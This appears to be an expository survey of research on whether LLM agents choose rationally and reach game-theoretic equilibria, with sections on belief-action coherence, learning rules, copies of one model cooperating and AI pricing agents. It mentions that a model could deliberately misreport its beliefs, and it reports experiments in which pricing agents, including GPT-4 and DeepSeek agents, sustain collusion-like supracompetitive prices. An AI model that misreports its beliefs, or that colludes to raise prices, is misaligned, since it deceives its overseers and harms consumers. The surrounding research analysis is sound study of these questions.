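where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but β varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The fitted functions give them 8.4 and 9.6 for Qwen, which should take the second, and 4.3 and −2.2 for Ministral, which should take the first. A client who left the choice to an AI adviser would get a different portfolio depending on which model the adviser ran on.

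### Models that reason before answering

Most agents now write out some reasoning before they act, and this seems to make their choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned first satisfied these axioms more often, across families and sizes. The paper concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that using them in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

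That conclusion is harsher than Buchanan and Foster's about the same kind of model, but their tests made consistency easier. They used one kind of choice, described each option with two numbers and corrected for order.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. It used three basic pairs of gambles and varied the order, the wording (gains or losses) and whether the model had to explain its choices. It measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

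For the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. For leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. A low correlation doesn't prove inconsistency, since a risk-averse agent can turn down the option with the higher expected payoff and still satisfy every axiom. Better evidence that conversational models are less consistent is that the order of the options strongly influenced their choices but hardly affected those of reasoning models.

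The researchers also replaced stated odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, with a list of 20 or 100 past results. Conversational models changed their choices a lot, while reasoning models usually changed theirs moderately. Some change is reasonable, because a 70% chance might well produce 15 wins in 20 tries, which looks like 75%. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups.

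Reasoning does not remove every departure from the theory. Tak and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with the same prize but unknown odds. The model strongly preferred the known odds, although nothing in the question suggested that the unknown odds were worse.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

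A player in a game also needs to act on its beliefs. An analyst could ask an agent how likely its rival is to cut prices and then work out the agent's best response, but this fails if the agent does not base its choices on the probability it states.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of an illness and for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the illness, knowing the decision as well should not help predict who is actually ill.

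Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The 30% estimate was accurate on average, but half of the patients the model diagnosed were ill, compared with a sixth of the rest, so its diagnoses clearly drew on information that its estimates did not reflect.

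The researchers gave four medical tasks to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's illness that the stated probabilities left out. The gaps were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The researchers also tested whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards decisions that suit a sick patient, as it should. It clearly did in nine combinations, and only Llama on one task clearly violated this pattern. Even a model that passed both tests could be deliberately misreporting its beliefs, because the tests check only whether some nearly rational agent could have given the same answers.

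Small models do worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between about 2 and 12 billion parameters on questions that stated the cost of each mistake. In one example, giving a student unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, helping has an expected cost of 100(1 − p) and not helping has an expected cost of 1,000p, so the model should help whenever p is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models often acted against the probability they had just stated. They also changed that probability when they were shown the costs, although costs are not evidence about the student. Fine-tuning on worked examples of decisions made the models much more coherent, including on subjects that were not in the training data.

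The strongest recent models come much closer to choosing as a textbook rational agent would. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers about each case with a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

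For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of a model's answers ranked its other answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For the best models, asking directly for the probability just once gave over 90% of this predictive power. The researchers also presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act on the bet, but the strongest, including GPT-5.6 Terra, treated the three versions nearly alike. Analysts can expect a useful answer when they ask the strongest models for their beliefs, at least for single decisions with two possible outcomes.

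### Roles and payoffs

Even a consistent model may not maximise the payoffs an experimenter sets. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 invented scenarios. Each agent chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. Everyone choosing the green action was a Nash equilibrium in 41 scenarios, while in the other 12 the equilibrium was everyone choosing the harmful action, which they call the Tragedy of the Commons.

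The researchers varied whether agents received a description of their character's motives and whether agents saw the full table of payoffs. They tested Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

With the descriptions, agents almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when the table showed that it benefited them. The two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of runs, but only when the researchers both removed the descriptions and displayed the payoffs. Llama and Mistral did not reach it under any condition.

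The green scenarios suggest that Qwen does not become a rational player just because it can see the payoffs and has no role to act out. In those scenarios, showing the larger Qwen model exactly what each action paid and removing its role cut its rate of reaching an equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. Its success in the harmful scenarios after the same two changes may therefore reflect a leaning towards selfish-looking actions more than a calculation of best responses. The 96.1% is also weak evidence of rationality, because an agent that simply acted like an environmentalist would have reached the green equilibrium too.

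The role descriptions may have changed the agents' preferences. Suppose an activist gets a payoff of 3 for staying quiet and 1 for campaigning. If it also values acting in character at more than 2, campaigning is its best response, and the analyst was wrong to treat the payoff table as its utility function. An experimenter could check this by raising the reward for staying quiet, since an agent that weighed its role against the payoff would eventually switch, while one that ignored payoffs would keep campaigning. All four models were small, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in stronger models.

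### The player is the model with its prompt

If an agent chooses consistently, some utility function fits its choices, but that function may not be the one its owner wanted. Ministral's choice of the 10% portfolio is wrong for a client who doesn't mind risk, however consistently it makes such choices. Andrews also stresses this limit, and cites research in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

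Owners can change a model's preferences by training it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model twice, once towards a β of 0.0001 and once towards 0.0045. On new portfolios, its choices fitted β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated its position bias.

A prompt can change a model's preferences without any training. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to feel anger, it sometimes gambled even though the gamble was worth less on average than the certain amount. Emotional prompts lowered its score on the axioms only modestly, so the frightened and angry versions were each fairly consistent but had different attitudes to risk. Pooling their answers would mix these preferences and make the model look irrational, just as a country ruled by a random dictator has no stable utility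 function. Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. But a role can itself make choices less consistent, as in one study Andrews cites, where personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

An agent's beliefs also depend on the text it has already produced. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each beginning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the beginnings. So two copies of one model with the same instructions can enter a game with different beliefs.

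The player in a game is therefore the model together with everything in its context, including its prompt. Standard games keep each player's utility function fixed, but a rival's message might change an LLM agent's preferences, as the emotional prompts did. To predict a particular agent's play, an experimenter should test it with the instructions, role and kinds of message it will have in the game.

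## Whether interacting AI agents reach equilibrium

Agents whose choices are perfectly consistent can still fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, because each responds to what it expects the others to do, and those expectations may be wrong. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, says that game theory rests on two "heroic assumptions": that everyone maximises, and that everyone's expectations about the others are correct.

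The second assumption doesn't matter in a single round of the pricing game, since a low price is best whatever the rival does, but it does when agents have to coordinate. Suppose agents A and B each pick a data format, X or Y, and can work together only if they pick the same one. A prefers X and B prefers Y.

| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Y** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

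There is one Nash equilibrium where both agents pick X and another where both pick Y. But if each agent expects the other to give way, A picks X and B picks Y, and they earn nothing even though each has made its best response to its own beliefs.

Agents that play repeatedly can correct mistaken beliefs about each other, but simple ways of learning can fail. In the oldest model of such learning, which Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each agent expects the other to repeat its last move. Suppose two agents want to choose the same option, but A chooses X and B chooses Y. In the next round A switches to Y and B switches to X, so they mismatch again, and they keep swapping forever.

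Using the whole record may not help either. In "fictitious play", each agent estimates the other's probabilities from how often it has made each choice so far. A should pick X if it thinks B will pick X with a probability above 7/17, and B should pick X if it thinks A will do so with a probability above 10/17. Suppose both start with an estimate of one half, which counts as much as two rounds of evidence. They mismatch in the first round, because A picks X and B picks Y. As long as they have mismatched in every round, their estimates of the probability of X add up to 1, so A switches to Y exactly when B switches to X. They therefore never match, provided that an indifferent agent repeats its last choice.

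These agents have not reached an equilibrium, although their average play looks as if they had. A picks X in about 10/17 of the rounds and B picks it in about 7/17, which are the probabilities in the game's mixed equilibrium. Players who randomised with those probabilities would earn about 4.1 each per round, but these two earn 0. *Belief Learning*, a survey, warns that average play can approach a mixed equilibrium while the actual moves follow an obvious cycle.

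### Beliefs with a grain of truth

A more sophisticated agent considers many strategies its opponent might be following and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose A is 99% sure that B tosses a coin each round and gives a 1% chance to B always picking X. If B does always pick X, A's probability for that strategy rises to 91% after ten rounds, because a coin would produce ten Xs in a row only once in 1,024 tries. A then expects X in the next round with a probability of about 96%. If A had given the true strategy no chance, its forecast would have stayed at 50% however many rounds it observed.

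*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually predict one another accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs, update by Bayes' rule, best-respond to their beliefs and do not rule out the strategies that the others are really using. The last condition is met if each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small, which Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth".

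The equilibrium is that of the repeated game, so the folk theorem still applies and an analyst cannot tell from the result which equilibrium to expect. The players also learn only about situations that arise. Two sellers may price low for ever because each wrongly believes that the other would ignore a price rise, and since neither tries one, neither finds out. Their moves match an equilibrium despite these false beliefs. "Close to equilibrium" means that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that play may still stay far from every exact equilibrium for ever.

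### When learning and optimising conflict

The grain of truth is hard to obtain because each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs. A's beliefs therefore have to allow for whatever B's beliefs lead B to do, and vice versa. In fictitious play, for example, each player acts as if the other chose moves with fixed probabilities, but both keep changing their moves in response to each other, so neither has fixed probabilities.

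Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem is general. In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy three reasonable conditions about the set of strategies that players consider:

- **Learnability:** if the players use any strategies from the set, they learn to predict each other.
- **Diversity:** if the set includes a strategy, it also includes certain variations on it.
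- **Consistency:** the set includes each player's best response to its own beliefs.

Suppose each player believes that the other's moves depend on at most the last five rounds. The first two conditions hold, but a player must remember more than five rounds to work out which of these strategies the other is using, so the player's best response lies outside the set.

The conflict comes from what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". If A's strategy is always to pick X, a diverse set must also include an opponent that always picks Y. A would learn to predict this opponent, and picking X would then no longer be a best response.

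Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that in a game like this one the evil twin also harms itself, since it too earns 0. A rational opponent would not behave that way forever, so A does not need to be able to learn that behaviour. Norman requires players to learn only the play that results when both optimise, and proves that this is enough for them to approach a Nash equilibrium.

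The repair fails in games like matching pennies, where A wins if two coins match and B wins if they differ. An opponent there gains by outguessing A. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" and calls the class of games where this problem arises MM\*. A game belongs to MM\* if, for every player, the most the player can secure by openly choosing one action and letting the other respond in its own interest is less than the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold that player.

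In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a player that reveals its coin gets 0, which is less than the one half that an opponent can hold it to by randomising. The game is therefore in the class. In the format game, A can get 10 by announcing X, which is more than the roughly 4.1 that an opponent could hold it to, so the game is outside the class. The pricing game is also outside, because both payoffs are 10. Even within the class, Norman's impossibility result applies only if the players are sufficiently impatient.

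Another way to supply a grain of truth is to enlarge the set of strategies until it contains its own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. Bayesian players who know the game then learn to play near an equilibrium. Players who don't know the game can keep a "dogmatic" belief that they never test, such as that any departure from their current behaviour would be disastrous. Agents that act on a randomly sampled hypothesis avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the approach further, but acknowledges that convergence is natural only if it is natural for all the players to share one oracle.

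All of these results also require players to take account of each other's payoffs in some way. As *Belief Learning* explains, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule with a limited memory can reach equilibrium in every game if a player's behaviour does not depend directly on the other's payoffs. An AI agent bidding against a stranger's agent will often not know the other agent's payoffs.

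### Sampling a guess and responding to it

Yamin and colleagues found that language models do not reliably choose the best response to the probabilities they state, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not cover them directly. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, replaces the best response with a rule that may be closer to what a model does. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and chooses the best response as if that hypothesis were certain.

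The proof that such agents end up near equilibrium has four steps.

1. **Sampling costs little once the agent is nearly sure.** With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of its hypotheses. This is the chance that two separate draws would differ. If an agent gives two hypotheses 90% and 10%, it loses at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it loses at most about 0.02.
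2. **Some uncertainty is harmless.** If two hypotheses give every plan the same value from now on, it makes no difference which one the agent draws. The agent's loss therefore disappears as evidence rules out the hypotheses that would change its decision problem.
3. **Forecasts become accurate.** By Kalai and Lehrer's argument, an agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth learns to predict the moves that actually occur.
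4. **Accurate forecasts and nearly optimal plans give play close to an equilibrium.** The agents may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. The proof changes their strategies in those situations only, which turns them into an approximate Nash equilibrium with almost the same moves.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, there comes a time after which play always stays close to some approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. It requires the following:

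- The same agents play the same game for ever and see all of one another's moves.
- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the others' true strategies are on it.
- The record of play eventually rules out every listed strategy that would change the agent's decision problem.
- Having chosen a plan, the agent carries it out.
- The game is outside the class MM\*.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The opponent is learning too, so its true strategy is its whole procedure for sampling hypotheses and responding to them. A short list of simple rules, such as "always price low" or "price high until undercut", will generally not include that procedure. The third condition can also easily fail. While two sellers both price high, a rival that would punish a price cut forever looks the same as one that would forgive it after three rounds. Kang meets this condition in the experiments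 by choosing lists without such indistinguishable strategies. The fourth condition may not hold either, because the agents in the experiments make a new plan every round and don't necessarily carry out the earlier one.

Kang extends the theorem to agents that do not know their own payoffs and see only noisy results. These agents sample a payoff table as well as a strategy, again from a finite list that contains the truth. A weaker theorem covers agents that predict only the next move and respond to it. These agents approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the pricing game means low prices, no matter how patient their owners are.

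### Five repeated games

Kang tested these predictions on pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. They played five games. One was the format game above, with the same payoffs, and another was a prisoner's dilemma. In the other three, two firms decided when to run promotions, a helper decided whether to support someone who could work or shirk, and a seller chose a quality that the buyer could not see in advance. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

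The model played in three ways. In the first, it answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. In the third, the full method, it named the strategy the opponent seemed to be following, and a planner worked out the response.

The first test passed any move that was part of an equilibrium of the single round or of a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that direct answers scored 0% in the buyer-seller game. The test was lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, it accepted both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a pair failed only when the players chose differently.

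In the second test, only the cooperative equilibrium counted toward the score, and the prompts told every agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Direct answers and one-step prediction scored 0% in all five games, while the full method scored at least 99.5%. The third test also hid the payoffs, so each agent saw only its own results with random noise added. The table gives the share of moves that followed the cooperative equilibrium.

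| Game | Full method, payoffs known | Direct answer, payoffs hidden | One-step prediction, payoffs hidden | Full method, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller and buyer | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

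The high scores in Kang's experiment show that a planner with a good forecast can keep to a cooperative path. This is narrower than Kang's conclusion that off-the-shelf reasoning agents can reach stable play without special training. In the full method, a prompt tells Qwen which strategy label to expect, and Qwen then picks a label from a list. Ordinary code simulates each possible reply and plays the best one, so Qwen never chooses a move. The scores are therefore little evidence that Qwen would find a cooperative path by its own reasoning, and no evidence about larger models.

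Self-play also makes the task easier, because both copies had the same list of strategies and the same hint about which one to expect. Agents from rival developers might not consider the strategies that the others use. The theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes, so an analyst who expects two purchasing agents to meet thirty times cannot infer from it that they will be near equilibrium by the end.

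### Learning from regret

Some learning rules don't use beliefs about the opponent. They track average regret, the difference between what an agent earned per round and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action against the same moves by the others. One simple rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more the agent would have earned so far by always taking it. Such rules push average regret towards zero against any opponent, and the agent needs to know only its own payoffs.

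Low regret keeps agents from getting stuck in some bad outcomes. The two agents that never agreed on a format earned nothing, but B picked X in 7 of 17 rounds, so A would have earned about 4.1 a round by always picking X. An agent with low regret could not have stayed in that cycle.

If all players have vanishing regret, their average play approaches a set of outcomes that includes the Nash equilibria and others. Suppose two agents share a server, and each can wait or go ahead.

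| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A scheduler picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both wait, only A goes, or only B goes. It tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to go knows the other will wait, so it goes, since going yields 7 and waiting yields 6. An agent told to wait knows the other is equally likely to wait or go. Its expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from waiting and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going, so it waits.

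Since neither agent gains by disobeying, this is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each agent earns 5 on average, for a total of 10. The best Nash equilibrium gives a total of about 9.3, so no random choice among Nash equilibria could do as well.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less than a correlated equilibrium, because each agent only has to prefer following the scheduler to committing to one action before it hears its instruction. Agents whose regret vanishes approach this wider set of equilibria. They approach the correlated equilibria only if no agent would have gained by switching from one action to another every time it used the first. Neither result requires an actual scheduler, because agents that react to the same history can come to act as if they had one.

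This reliability comes with vaguer predictions. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false, so an analyst can rule out fewer outcomes. The results also describe averages over all rounds played, and the moves in any particular round may look quite different.

Regret has a blind spot in repeated games too. If two sellers both price high for 100 rounds, each earns 15 a round but would have earned 22 by pricing low against the same moves, so each has a regret of 7. The calculation ignores the fact that the rival would have reacted. Sellers that push this kind of regret to zero must end up pricing low in almost every round, although far-sighted sellers could have sustained high prices. (Learning algorithms that sellers use in practice need not minimise regret, and some of them reach higher prices.)

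### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In a Nash equilibrium, players choose independently, but copies of one model may not, even without a scheduler or any communication. Suppose the two sellers in a single round of the pricing game are the same program, which uses no randomness and receives the same prompt in both shops. They will set the same price, so the only possible outcomes are 15 each or 10 each. The argument for cooperation is that a copy that knows this should price high, because the other copy will make the same choice.

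The match need not be perfect. If r is the probability that the other seller makes the same choice, then

- pricing high earns 15r + 5(1 − r) = 5 + 10r on average
- pricing low earns 10r + 22(1 − r) = 22 − 12r on average

so pricing high is better when r is above 17/22, or about 77%.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by its effects, rejects this calculation. One copy's choice does not affect the other's, which may already have been made on another machine. Whatever the other copy does, pricing low earns 5 or 7 more than pricing high. Pricing high is evidence that the other copy also prices high, but the theorist thinks it is a mistake to choose an action for that reason. Similarly, people who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than others, but leaving an umbrella at home does not prevent rain.

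Defenders of cooperation answer that copies who reason as they do earn 15, while copies who reason causally earn 10. Causal theorists accept these figures but deny that they show cooperation is rational, because they think the game rewards players for being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that members of a group who each pursue their goals rationally may all do worse than if they had not.

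A developer who writes one program for both shops determines both prices, so even a causal decision theorist would advise the developer to make it price high. This remains true if the program randomises and the copies draw separately. If each copy prices high with probability q, each shop earns 10 + 7q − 2q² on average, which is highest when q = 1. The dispute is about what a copy should do if it is already running and free to decide.

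The definition of a rational agent leaves open whether the probabilities an agent assigns to the other player's choices may depend on its own choice. To predict what copies of a model will do, an analyst therefore has to find out whether they reason this way and how closely their choices match. Two runs of one model can reach different beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder found, and agents with different owners will have different prompts, so the copies' choices may match less than their shared weights suggest.

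Similarity between agents can also make coordination harder. In the server game, identical programs without randomness either both wait or both go, so they can never take turns. Riedl's number-guessing groups faced the same difficulty.

When copies of a model cooperate, they may have reasoned that they would choose alike, or the model may be inclined to cooperate with anybody. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the model truthfully whether it faces a copy or a different system and comparing its choices in the two cases, as some studies of public goods games between AI agents do.

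### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, whichever side of that dispute is right. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move. If neither player could gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

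In the pricing game, both sellers could submit a program that prices high if the other program's text is identical to its own, and low otherwise. The two texts match, so both sellers earn 15. A seller that submitted anything else would face a low price and earn at most 10. A causal theorist can agree that submitting this program is rational, because here changing programs would change the rival's price.

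Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. The folk theorem gives a similar result for a long series of rounds, but program equilibrium needs only one. Both leave the analyst with too many equilibria. For example, two programs that always price low are also in equilibrium.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both sellers price low. A more robust program prices high with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates how the rival's program would respond to it and copies that response. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one simulation hits the 5% case and prices high. The others copy that price, so both sellers price high. A rival that always prices low faces a high price only 5% of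 the time and earns 10.6 on average, less than it would have earned by cooperating.

Other designs cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Their behaviour can be hard to predict, and researchers have found designs that look cooperative but defect against each other.

LLM agents fit this model poorly so far. An agent could not tell what a rival will do by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters. It could run a copy of the rival instead, but it would also need the rival's instructions and recent messages, which a competing firm has good reason to keep secret.

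## AI agents that set prices

When a company lets an algorithm set its prices, one program makes the decision, so economists no longer have to ask whether the people inside the firm act as a single seller. The program may still not choose as a rational seller would, and several such programs may not reach an equilibrium. Researchers can test both in a simulated market, where they know the costs and demand and can rerun the same competition many times.

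### Identical and differentiated goods

In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulate such a market with a cost of 0.10 per unit and total demand of 1,000 units. Prices rise in steps of 0.013 up to 0.36, the most that customers will pay. If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 130, but one that drops to 0.347 sells all 1,000 units and earns 247. Undercutting raises a seller's profit at every shared price above 0.126. At 0.126, each seller earns 13 and would still earn 13 after dropping one step. The single-round equilibrium is therefore close to cost, even with only two sellers.

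Most experiments use differentiated goods, where a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. In the standard version each unit costs 1, and seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. The single-round equilibrium price is 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 per round. Economists call any price above this competitive level supracompetitive. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each.

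As in the pricing game, repetition changes the prediction. If its rival charges 1.92, a seller earns the most in a single round by undercutting to about 1.66, for a profit of 0.412. The threat of permanent low prices can sustain 1.92 if the discount factor is at least (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Experimenters usually set the discount factor at 0.95, so sellers could hold the monopoly price, but charging 1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium.

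### Programs that learn by trial and error

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put two Q-learning programs into this market. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It had 15 prices to choose from, and a situation was the pair of prices in the previous round, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program revised the entry it had just used:

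new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

At first the programs picked many prices at random, but they did so less over time. After about a million rounds they settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both prices soon climbed back. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish undercutting, as players do in the folk theorem.

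Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question that reading. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and reproduced the original pattern. On average, prices settled 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In 1,013 pairs, when one program was forced to undercut its rival, the rival then cut its own price. They then switched off learning and examined what the programs would do in other situations.

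In 960 pairs, forcing one program to *raise* its price also led its rival to cut its own. This could still be punishment, because a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed path. But in 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after an undercut isn't evidence that a punishment had ended.

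The strongest evidence comes from calculating what a program could earn by undercutting its partner. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs, as expected if the partner punishes price cuts. But the best long-run strategy against the partner's fixed strategy earned 17.5% more on average than continuing to cooperate. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy, so those pairs were not in equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because neither program had found the better strategy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way to the monopoly level, so the programs had learned strategies that kept prices high only with the partner they had trained with.

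Other learning methods may produce real punishments. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic programs. These adjust a whole pricing rule after each batch of experience, whereas Q-learning changes one table entry at a time. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made one-round deviations unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically gain only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating, so those pairs were also close to equilibrium. However, one-round deviations were also unprofitable in most of the Q-learning pairs, and a longer deviation might still have been profitable against some of the programs in the 36%.

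Whether pricing programs could reach high prices in a real market depends as much on how fast they learn as on their strategies. If prices change every hour, a million rounds take more than a century. Frick's programs could reach high prices in about 50,000 rounds, which would take about six years.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

A seller can also set a high price because it misjudges its customers. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from past sales. In one example, costs are zero and a seller's average sales are 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint revenue is 2.08.

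If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that ignores its rival's price will estimate its sales as 2.5 − 0.6p, because whenever it raises its price, the rival's price also rises and sends some customers back. It therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and charges 2.5/1.2 = 2.08. Both sellers then charge exactly the cartel price, though neither has made a threat or knows that the other exists.

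This outcome is fragile. Wu and Zeevi proved that if both sellers ignore each other and gradually stop experimenting with prices, early chance events determine whether prices settle near the competitive level, near the cartel level or in between. If the sellers keep experimenting independently, the accidental link between their prices disappears and both end up at the competitive price, although the experiments cost them revenue. A seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates earns more than one that does not, whatever the rival does. Rational owners would therefore both choose programs that use the rival's price, and the market would become competitive.

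### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need a million rounds of practice to set prices above the competitive level. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first pricing experiments with them, in which two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes on its plans. One prompt told agents to avoid anything that would undermine long-run profit, while another also mentioned that a lower price sells more. Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices, but the first led to much higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price.

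Many agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned some runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing fear of a price war, and let it choose again. The agent chose a higher price, which is better evidence of an effect than the notes alone.

Later work qualified the size of the effect. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below the competitive level.

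### Patient, impatient and poorly informed sellers

Real competitors will seldom run identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested differences between agents one at a time, mostly using a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents one of 0. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

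| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
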